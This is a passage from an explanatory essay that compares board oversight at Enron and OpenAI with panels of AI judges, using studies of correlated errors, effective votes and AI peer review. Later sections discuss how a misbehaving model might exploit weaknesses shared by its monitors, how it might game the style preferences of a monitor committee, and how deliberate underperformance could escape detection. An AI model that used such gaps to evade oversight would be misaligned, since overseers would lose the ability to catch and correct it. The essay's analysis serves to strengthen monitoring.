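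| Subject | What directors knew | What they could have found by asking | What they said nobody told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastow's funds | He had a conflict of interest, and one fund had brought Enron $2 billion in cash flow in six months | The funds' report to their own investors, which claimed a 69% return | Several other Enron employees had invested too |
| The Raptors | They relied on Enron's own shares | Why a list showed four Raptors when the board had approved three | The shells ran into credit problems within months |
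| Andersen's opinion | It rated parts of the accounting as high risk | What its partners thought in private | The partners had serious concerns about Enron's accounting |
| Lay's credit line | The board's pay committee had granted it | How often he used it | He drew $77 million in a year and repaid it in shares |
| An employee's letter of August 2001 | Someone had raised concerns about Fastow's funds | The letter itself | It warned of accounting scandals and named the Raptors |

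The board relied on regular reviews to keep Fastow's deals fair, but the reviews were superficial. In February 2000, the audit committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on a single sheet of paper that described eight deals in at most ten words each. No member ever asked for the approval forms, which were typically only a few pages long.

In October 2000, the finance committee asked for a review of what Fastow was earning from his funds. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the pay committee, twice asked Enron's head of compensation about the outside income of all senior officers. He did not name Fastow because he wanted to avoid starting gossip. She did not supply the information, and he let the matter drop. A year later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Fastow had made millions, LeMaistre and Duncan telephoned Fastow to ask how much he had made, and he told them $45 million. LeMaistre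 wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

That call supports both sides. Fastow also said that only one other Enron employee had a stake in the funds, which was false, so Duncan may be right that Fastow would have answered some questions only with lies. But his answer to a direct question about money ended his career at Enron, and the directors could have asked that question a year earlier. They also already knew enough to refuse him permission in the first place. An Andersen accountant who heard of the plan in 1999 wondered in an email why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it.

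The subcommittee chose its warning signs with hindsight from three years of documents, and Time's *Enron's Board Games* quotes a lawyer for the directors calling the subcommittee's report "very unfair". However, a committee that the board itself had set up reached much the same conclusion, finding that a more aggressive and vigilant board could have prevented the abuses or detected them earlier.

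### Why independence and expertise did not help

Most of Enron's directors were outsiders, but most of them had financial ties to the company. Enron paid one of them $493,914 for consulting in 2000. Enron and Lay had given nearly $600,000 over five years to a cancer centre that two directors had led. As a federal regulator, Wendy Gramm had promoted an exemption that benefited Enron, and a few months later she joined its board, where she served on the audit committee. Directors received about $350,000 a year in cash and shares, more than twice the average at large American companies. Much of it was in stock options, which gain value when the share price rises but cost the holder nothing when it falls.

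The directors were also well qualified. Many knew a great deal about accounting and complex finance, and Jaedicke had been dean of Stanford's business school. Their expertise may have made them more impressed by the Raptors rather than more suspicious. An Enron employee told the subcommittee's staff about overhearing a director suggest to Fastow that the company patent the design and sell it to others.

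The people responsible for checking Enron's deals also relied on one another. An Andersen partner who thought Fastow's first fund was a bad idea said the firm would accept it only if the board approved. The directors were reassured by Andersen's acceptance. They also believed three senior officers were approving each deal between Enron and the funds. Two of these officers looked only at narrow questions of procedure or risk, and the third, Jeffrey Skilling, later testified that he had not been required to approve the deals. Nobody checked whether the prices were fair to Enron. A committee of AI monitors could fail in the same way if each monitor treats the others' approval as a reason to look less closely.

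Andersen had its own reasons to go along. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and Andersen had helped design the deals it then audited. The audit committee asked the firm every year whether it was independent. When a senator asked Jaedicke at the hearing whether he had ever known an auditor to answer no, he said that such an auditor would not last very long.

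### How often directors disagree

Enron's directors could recall only two dissenting votes over many years. Other boards also rarely vote against managers, so this record alone doesn't show that Enron's board was unusually passive.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied the minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, covering a year at each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government owned a large stake. The minutes recorded what everyone said. Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 items by hand, noting for example whether the board made a decision and whether it followed the chief executive's proposal.

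Boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or in part, on only 2.5% of decisions. They asked for more information on 8% of items and took some initiative on 8.1%. Since each meeting covered several items, the board did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings. Managers offered more than one option in only 1% of decisions, so directors could usually only accept or reject a single proposal.

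A vote also comes too late to capture some disagreements. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that both wanted deep cuts to the annual budget. One told the chief executive to draw up a new budget, which counted as a disagreement. The other approved the original budget after its chief executive said that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, so the vote did not reflect the dispute recorded in the minutes. Similarly, at least two of the four chief executives who left or were leaving during the study had been pushed out, although outsiders may have thought they left voluntarily.

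These companies were unusual in that ministers appointed the directors, who received a small fixed fee for each meeting. The minutes also leave out private conversations. But interviews with directors of large American companies suggest that they avoid confronting the chief executive, so the low rate of disagreement is probably not unique to Israel. Because disagreement is rare, a count of votes is a poor measure of how well a board oversees its managers. Enron's board differed more clearly in how little it asked about proposals as strange as Fastow's.

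### What a lone dissenter risks

In 2004, China began to require listed companies to publish each independent director's votes and the reasons for any dissent. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) collects the 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. They came from about 0.6% of board meetings. Only one director dissented in roughly two-thirds of cases, and 92% of the proposals passed. The typical board had nine members, three of them independent, so the independent directors could not block a proposal by themselves.

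Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals can't explain the results. Directors in their first three-year term, who could be reappointed for a second and final one, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their final term. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders were also less likely to dissent, which fits Hwang and Kim's findings on chief executives' pay. Lawyers dissented most and people who ran other companies least.

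The companies reappointed 44.6% of the dissenters and 55.6% of the others. If dissenting lowers a director's chance of keeping her seat by 11 percentage points and has an 8% chance of stopping a proposal, she gains by dissenting only if stopping it is worth more to her than about 1.38 times the value of her seat. The proposal might cost shareholders millions, but she owns few shares. This estimate is rough, since some dissenters may have wanted to leave and some of the failed proposals would have failed without them.

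Dissent did have effects outside the boardroom. Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, banks lent the companies less, and regulators almost always investigated. A Chinese director's "no" thus worked mainly by alerting outsiders. American companies do not publish individual directors' votes, so a dissenter there could lose her seat without alerting investors, banks or regulators.

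It is unclear whether dissent helps directors' careers in the long run. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained more seats at other companies and faced fewer penalties when their own company had broken the rules. However, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (2018), which studied the critical opinions that Chinese directors published, found that vigilant directors tended to lose directorships. It suggests that companies may prefer lenient directors. The two studies examine different acts and use different comparison groups, so both could be right.

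The risk of being punished for staying silent also affects how directors vote. According to *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Chinese directors became more likely to vote against management after regulators penalised a fellow director in their network for negligence. The effect was stronger when the two directors shared personal characteristics.

### Groupthink or prudent silence

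*Victims of Groupthink* (1972), by the psychologist Irving Janis, offers a different explanation for silence. Janis studied disasters in American foreign policy, such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and argued that members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement more than a realistic view of their options. The danger is greatest when the group is under stress and cut off from outsiders, and when its leader states a preference early. Members then suppress their own doubts, take other people's silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some also shield the group from unwelcome information. Janis's remedies included having leaders withhold their opinions at first, bringing in outside experts, and assigning a member to argue the opposite case.

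Experiments only partly support this theory. Flowers (1977) had teams discuss a difficult case under leaders who either invited other views or pushed their own solution from the start. The teams with pushy leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Janis had treated closeness as the main cause, but teams of people who knew each other did no worse than teams of strangers. Later experiments on closeness gave mixed results. Newly released documents have also weakened his leading example, the Bay of Pigs decision. Kramer (1998) used them to argue that President Kennedy's political worries explain the decision better than groupthink does.

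Even Arthur Schlesinger's silence, the best known in that story, may have been deliberate. Schlesinger, an adviser who had opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion, later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings. But he added that objecting would have achieved little except to earn him a reputation as a nuisance. A director who expects to lose the vote, and perhaps her seat, has a similar reason to stay quiet.

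Both explanations predict unanimous votes, but they differ on what the members privately think. Members affected by groupthink may lose their doubts altogether, while prudent members keep theirs and wait for a safer moment to raise them. Enron's board seems to fit Janis's description of groupthink well. Its directors called their relations harmonious, trusted the managers and didn't routinely meet without them, and they said afterwards that Fastow's conflict of interest had not troubled them. But the same legal counsel represented all 13 directors in the interviews, at a time when admitting to earlier doubts could have harmed them, so we can't tell from their statements which explanation is right.

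The Chinese evidence suggests that directors stayed silent at least partly out of prudence, because they dissented more when they had less to lose or when silence looked riskier. Asking someone to argue the opposite case might revive forgotten doubts, but it does little for a director who already knows what is wrong and is afraid to say so. She needs protection, or allies who will commit to objecting at the same time. An AI monitor has no seat to lose, so if it drops a correct objection after reading other monitors' verdicts, this kind of prudence is probably not the reason.

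### OpenAI's directors dismiss Sam Altman

OpenAI's board formally had more freedom to act than Enron's. It was the board of a nonprofit that controlled the company behind ChatGPT, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They gave little explanation beyond saying that he had been "not consistently candid" with them, as quoted in Board Agenda.

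One of the four, Helen Toner, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Another of the four, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on material from another senior executive. He had considered the move for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. The board therefore used information from managers below the chief executive, as Fama and Jensen expected a working board to do, but it depended on those managers choosing to come forward.

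After the dismissal, Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. By November 21, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

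*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes this to OpenAI having limited the power of its shareholders but not that of its employees or its main supplier, Microsoft. Both groups also stood to gain from future profits, and OpenAI could not operate without them. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but they could not make the staff stay or make Microsoft keep cooperating with a company without its staff.

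In Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, a chief executive who is hard to replace gradually gains a friendlier board. This happened faster at OpenAI, where Altman's position was so strong that most of the directors who had opposed him were gone within a week. Enron's board, by contrast, easily removed Fastow, whom hardly anyone at the company still had a reason to defend.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the staff revolt corrected a mistake by the board or defeated legitimate oversight. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, on the day Altman rejoined the board. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion after a breakdown of trust, and had not expected to destabilise the company. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that concerns about product safety or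 OpenAI's finances had not caused the dismissal. These findings count against the view that the directors had uncovered some grave danger, but the full report is not public and the firm's client was the board that had replaced them. The directors' brief public statement also made the revolt harder to judge, since it gave employees little reason to take their side.

Tallarita concluded that independence from executives and investors is not enough, because directors also need a positive incentive to pursue the social goal. He suggested that outside scrutiny of their decisions might provide one. Such an incentive might help a board resolve to act, but OpenAI's directors did act. They lacked support from the people who would have had to carry out their decision.

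A committee of AI monitors with the power to block another model's work could face a similar problem. Blocking one small code change disrupts little, but if the committee objects to a model that writes most of a company's code, obeying it could halt the work of hundreds of engineers, who would have good reason to ask for an exception. A developer can check whether the committee is able to block work in practice by counting how often people overrule it when a deadline is at stake.

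## Nine AI judges that make the same mistakes

A unanimous board may include directors who are hiding their doubts. AI judges that vote without seeing one another's answers are under no pressure to agree, but they can still all be wrong about the same case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how much these shared mistakes weaken a panel. On most tasks, the nine judges together did worse than the best single judge.

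### A thousand questions with a hundred human answers each

Kohli's judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "It is raining" doesn't strictly follow from "A woman is holding an open umbrella", because she may be keeping off the sun, but some people would say it does. The questions came from ChaosNLI, which has 100 people's answers to each question. Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct.

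Kohli drew 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with equal numbers of questions on which people agreed closely, moderately and hardly at all. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use the task above. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge reads two observations and picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between. The nine judges, from seven model families, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each answered alone, in one word, and the most common answer became the panel's verdict. On MNLI, the individual judges got between 28% and 36% of the questions wrong.

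### How nine votes shrink to two

Suppose two judges each get 30% of the questions wrong. Both are wrong on 9% of the questions (0.3 × 0.3) if their errors are independent, and on 30% if they always fail on the same questions. The *correlation of errors*, written ρ, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Across the 36 pairs formed by Kohli's nine judges, the average correlation on MNLI was 0.391. At that correlation, two judges with 30% error rates would both be wrong on about 17% of the questions, almost twice the 9% expected from independent errors.

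The *effective number of votes* converts this correlation into a number of independent judges. Averaging k independent judges divides the random variation in their errors by k. When the errors are correlated, the variation that remains is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times as large, so the panel is worth only

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18.

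Adding judges with the same correlation barely helps. Three judges are equivalent to 1.68 independent votes, five to 1.95 and a hundred to 2.52. The number cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 2.6, however many similar judges a developer adds. A new judge could raise that limit only if its errors overlapped less with those of the others.

### The panel against its best member

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently. To allow for some questions being harder than others, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. The table includes a fourth test, RewardBench, in which the judges picked the better of two chatbot answers.

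| Dataset | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Panel if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two questions in a thousand. Weaker judges can outvote a strong one, and often do when they make the same mistakes. For six of the nine judges, dropping that judge alone would have made the panel more accurate on MNLI.

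Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and 90.9% of those answers were correct, an error rate of about one in 11. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, their unanimous answers would have been wrong about once in 5,000 questions. In fact-checking, several judges can likewise accept the same false claim, so *JuryProbe* (2026) checks the riskiest acceptances against evidence.

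Kohli's panel was still more reliable when it was unanimous, since it was right on only 63.1% of the questions that split it. A developer could have a person decide all the split votes. That would cover about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but the person would have to review 681 of the 1,000 questions, and the 29 unanimous errors would remain.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes did little to help. Dawid-Skene, a standard method, estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement among the judges. Shared errors can therefore make judges look reliable, and on MNLI the method lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%. Giving more weight to judges with better records, which requires knowing the correct answers to some questions, raised the panel's accuracy to 72.2%. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what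 independent judges would have achieved. Kohli also tried giving less weight to judges whose errors overlapped. This closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

The wording of the instructions did not explain the result either, since rephrasing them or reordering the possible answers barely changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

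### Would nine people do better?

Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would have 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the AI panel. Kohli simulated the human panel by drawing ten answers at random for each question, in proportion to how the 100 people had answered.

This procedure captures errors that people share because a question is confusing, but not errors that particular people tend to share across questions, because the third "person" on one question may be someone else on the next. It also compares ten people with nine models. At the same correlations, nine people would count as 3.9 to 5.5 votes, still well above the AI panel's 2.2 to 2.5. But the simulated people also fall far short of nine votes, so confusing questions must account for some of the AI panel's shortfall too.

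### Why the judges err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes in a much larger collection of more than 350 models. It measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, a public comparison of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

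Some of this overlap came from shared origins. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same underlying architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. A developer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they expect. Kohli's results are consistent with this, since the two judges whose errors were most similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (correlation 0.60), come from competing companies.

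These figures do not show why accurate models converge. The models may learn from much the same text, and their developers may train them in similar ways. A less worrying possibility is that the answer key is wrong on some questions, so two accurate models that both give the right answer appear to share a mistake. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and good models may have ruled out all but the most tempting one.

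Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. This adjustment matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong 82% of the time. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

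Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity between models affects oversight. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's as correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for those models' accuracy.

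Ignorance alone could produce this apparent favouritism. A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct, whoever wrote it. Starting a fresh conversation or hiding the author's name can reduce a judge's bias towards its own work, but would not correct this error. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer that it believes is wrong. Developers who use weaker models to monitor stronger ones are therefore likely to get some false alarms.

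### Newer judges and other tasks

Kohli's judges are no longer the best available, and monitors rarely have to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Several groups have since measured the dependence between judges with newer models or on other tasks. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on Kohli's three datasets, and had a different group of 32 judge whether online comments were toxic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better or safer of two chatbot answers. The judges in Shu's *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) decided whether computer programs were correct, and those in *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for products sold online.

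| Task | Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli's three datasets (Li and colleagues) | 32 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Toxic comments (Li and colleagues) | 32 | 1.7 |
| Better chatbot answer, small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 3.5 |
| Better chatbot answer, leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Correct programs (Shu) | 7 | about 2.6 |
| Product labels (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 2.6 |

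The number of independent votes a panel is worth depends on the judges and on what researchers count as an error. Li and colleagues got higher figures, between 2.3 and 3.8, when they measured how well the panel reproduced the whole spread of human answers instead of only the most common one. But no panel in the table was worth nearly as many independent votes as it had judges. On Kohli's datasets, 32 newer models were worth slightly fewer votes than the original nine. The newer models' errors must therefore have been more strongly correlated, perhaps because these models are more accurate, or because the panel included up to five models from one company.

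Hossain and colleagues compared strong and weak judges more directly. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better chatbot answer 91–93% of the time, while five small models averaged 66%. Errors correlated at 0.56 among the three strong judges and 0.20 among the small ones. The first figure is uncertain because the strong judges made only about 30 errors each (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), but the gap is too large to be chance. On the safety task, the same three judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority verdict only 68%.

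Even a judge of a different design can repeat the others' mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three ordinary AI judges with Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers and writes no reasoning. The tasks included grading essays and chemistry answers. On the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

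The effective number can also be a misleading warning sign. Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that a group of judges known to favour an answer because of its position would be wrong together more often. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, which looks like an improvement, but the panel's verdicts became less reliable. An average over all pairs of judges can hide a group that fails together, so a developer also needs to check which judges fail on which cases.

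### What a panel is still good for

Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that a panel of three small models was a better judge than GPT-4, which seems to contradict Kohli. They compared the panel with GPT-4 and with each of its own members, not with the average judge, as Kohli says in explaining the difference. The comparison with the panel's own members looks much like Kohli's. They measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On two of three sets of factual questions, the panel barely beat whichever member did best (0.763 to 0.749 and 0.906 to 0.902), and on the third it was slightly behind (0.867 to 0.873). It had a clearer lead at ranking chatbots by quality.

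GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830, so the panel did outperform it. But GPT-4 did worse partly because of its instructions. On the first set of questions, telling it not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A panel usually beats a judge chosen without much information, but it doesn't reliably beat the best judge for the task. Both effects appear in Kohli's data, where the average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI questions, the panel on 72.0% and the best judge on 71.8%. A developer needs cases with known answers to find the best judge, and has to look again for each new task because the best judge can change. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Without known answers, using a panel protects the developer from relying on a single bad judge. A panel also evens out the quirks of individual judges. Verga and colleagues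 found that, on one set of harder questions, the panel's errors in scoring different models varied less than GPT-3.5's, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points compared with 6.1.

Sometimes a panel does beat all its members. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and instructions, outperformed every individual judge even though it had only 2.6 effective votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with new instructions.

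A developer can also choose members that make different mistakes. For each dataset, Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of the 32 models and replaced at most two of them to make the panel more diverse. When they looked for the most diverse panel that was still more accurate than the original, they removed models ranked between first and sixth for accuracy and added models ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These small gains are probably overstated, because they chose the panels using the same questions they tested them on.

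Adding weaker judges can make a panel more diverse but less accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones and got 3.8 effective votes, far more than the 1.4 from a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Yet the larger panel chose the better chatbot answer 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel. On the safety task, the larger panel beat the smaller one by only ten cases out of 300. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, found that a panel of monitors had less of an advantage over its best member as the members improved.

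### From labelling sentences to catching misconduct

Many of Kohli's questions have no clear answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI questions, while independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. In 22 of the 51, no answer was chosen by half the people. On average, 35% of people agreed with the panel's supposedly wrong answer. A convention shared by the judges, such as reading a sentence more strictly than most people do, would count as a shared mistake here. Rao and Callison-Burch raise a similar point about their graders, most of which gave lower marks than people did.

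But ambiguity does not explain the whole result. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The effective number of votes was also low on RewardBench, where the correct answers do not depend on a vote, and in Shu's study, where tests determined whether a program was correct.

The bigger difficulty is that monitoring differs from labelling sentences. Nobody wrote Kohli's questions to fool the judges, whereas a misbehaving model might look for the weaknesses that its monitors share. Misses and false alarms also have different consequences, but the correlation combines them. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of misconduct, and the developer investigates whenever either raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, 1% of misconduct escapes both. If their misses are as strongly correlated as the errors of Kohli's judges, 4.5%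 escapes. The second monitor is still worth having, but it catches about half of what the first misses, instead of nine-tenths. A study of sentence labelling can't supply the right correlation for this calculation, so a developer has to measure it on cases of misconduct.

Shu's study suggests that a different kind of evidence, such as test results, can be more useful than another judge's opinion. Seven AI judges read 3,241 programs without running them, and their majority verdict was right 82.4% of the time. One program had to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. Its formula was correct (it gives 18 for two-digit numbers), but the judges rejected the program by four votes to three, and one judge gave a faulty derivation of its own. Running a fifth of the available tests showed that the program worked.

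Accuracy rose to 85.6% when Shu let such a test replace one of the majority's votes wherever the judges had split four to three. It could not rise much further, because 370 of the panel's 569 errors had the support of at least five judges, too many for one changed vote to overturn. The partial test alone was 87.6% accurate. This comparison favors the test, since Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set of tests, and a partial run can never reject such a program. Many kinds of misconduct, such as failing a task on purpose, have no equivalent test.

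A developer that must rely on AI monitors can use the planted cases that expose a lenient monitor to check which monitors miss the same misconduct, too. Suppose that, out of 100 planted cases, monitor A misses 5, B misses 6 and C misses 12. If A and B both miss the same 4 cases, while A and C both miss only 1, then A and C together let less misconduct through than A and B, even though B is more accurate than C. The developer would still have to check that C does not raise too many false alarms.

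## Eight AI reviewers discussing scientific papers

Kohli's nine judges voted without seeing one another's answers. Letting them talk first could help, because a judge that spots a mistake could point it out, but it could also lead judges to drop correct answers to match the rest. Scientific conferences are a good test because they put each paper through several rounds of comment and record what the reviewers thought. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, put panels of up to eight AI models through the whole review process.

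### Separate reviews

At a machine-learning conference, several researchers review a paper separately, listing its weaknesses and giving it a score. The authors answer the criticisms in a rebuttal. The reviewers then discuss the paper and may change their scores, and a senior researcher called the area chair decides whether to accept it. Wei and colleagues repeated these stages with AI reviewers on 1,404 papers submitted to six conferences between 2021 and 2025, and compared the results with the recorded human judgments. The eight models came from different families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

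Individually, the models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3 did best. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

The second finding largely explains the first. Suppose the correlation of errors is 0.1 among people and 0.3 among models. The formula for the effective number of votes then makes eight models equivalent to 2.6 independent reviewers, and three people equivalent to 2.5. So if each model is as accurate as each person, three people do about as well as eight models.

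The models also overlooked the same things. Their eight reviews combined left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. Human reviewers overlook things too, so this figure alone doesn't show that the models are worse. But shared omissions limit what a discussion can achieve, because reviewers are unlikely to discuss a weakness that none of them has noticed.

*Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found a similar lack of variety when it compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, in 2026. AI reviewers agreed too much about each paper, and their reviews of different papers were too alike, which it calls a "hivemind" effect. Some of this may be a matter of style, and the full paper includes questions about how much of the effect comes from stock phrasing and how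 much from reviewers making the same criticisms.

The position paper also found that asking a language model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers, even though the science stayed the same. If all the reviewers on a panel favor the same style of prose, an author who learns to raise one reviewer's scores will probably raise the others' too. A model could similarly exploit preferences shared by the committee of monitors overseeing it.

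### What discussion did to the scores

The AI reviewers moved together through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when models read one another's reviews, their ratings grew closer to each other but no closer to the human ratings. For example, suppose that two models give a paper 4 and 8 out of 10, and people give it 3. If both models settle on 6 after talking, they agree, but their average is still three points above the human rating.

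Discussions among human reviewers have much the same problem. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes several studies of whether the agreement reviewers reach in discussion carries over to another panel. In an experiment with grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, Pier and colleagues (2017) found that reviewers on the same panel agreed more after discussion, but different panels agreed less with each other. Fogelholm and colleagues studied 65 medical grant proposals and found that two panels agreed equally poorly whether they discussed the proposals or just averaged their scores (0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). At the NeurIPS conference in 2021, the correlation between two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

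It would therefore be unfair to fault AI reviewers just for coming to agree without becoming more accurate. Their particular weakness is that they share more errors from the start.

Discussion can also hide disagreement that a developer could use to decide which cases to send to a person, since a vote may be unanimous only because the doubters gave way. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that when models consulted one another on medical questions, they agreed more often, but their agreement became a poorer guide to which questions a person should handle.

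### Nine models make the final decision

Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chairs, deciding whether to accept papers based on either AI reviews or the original human reviews. With AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% with human reviews, according to Newsroom America. The conference had rejected one paper that all nine models accepted when given AI reviews, though most of them rejected it when given the human reviews.

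These verdicts were far from independent. If each of the nine had independently disagreed with the conference on 30% of submissions, all nine would have disagreed with it on only about 2 submissions in 100,000. The verdicts may have been linked partly because all nine decision-makers read the same reviews. When the reviews leave out a serious weakness, every decision-maker lacks the same information, and adding a tenth would not help. Enron's audit committee had a similar problem when it relied on one-page summaries of Fastow's deals.

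The comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, because the conferences based their decisions on them. Anyone who reads the same reviews as the original area chair is more likely to reach the same decision, even if the AI reviews are equally good. Some of the unanimous disagreements with the conferences may also have been correct, since nine good decision-makers would all disagree with a conference that had made a mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between models looks the same whether they are all right or all wrong.

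### When people are the wrong standard

Wei and colleagues measured agreement with human reviewers and conferences, not scientific truth. Their main measure of missed weaknesses gives models no credit for valid concerns that only the models raised. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that human judgment is a rough standard, since two committees of experts agreed only moderately about the same papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* also cites an estimate that reviewers used AI to help write at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews in 2024. If reviewers did the same at the conferences in this study, people and models may differ more than the results suggest.

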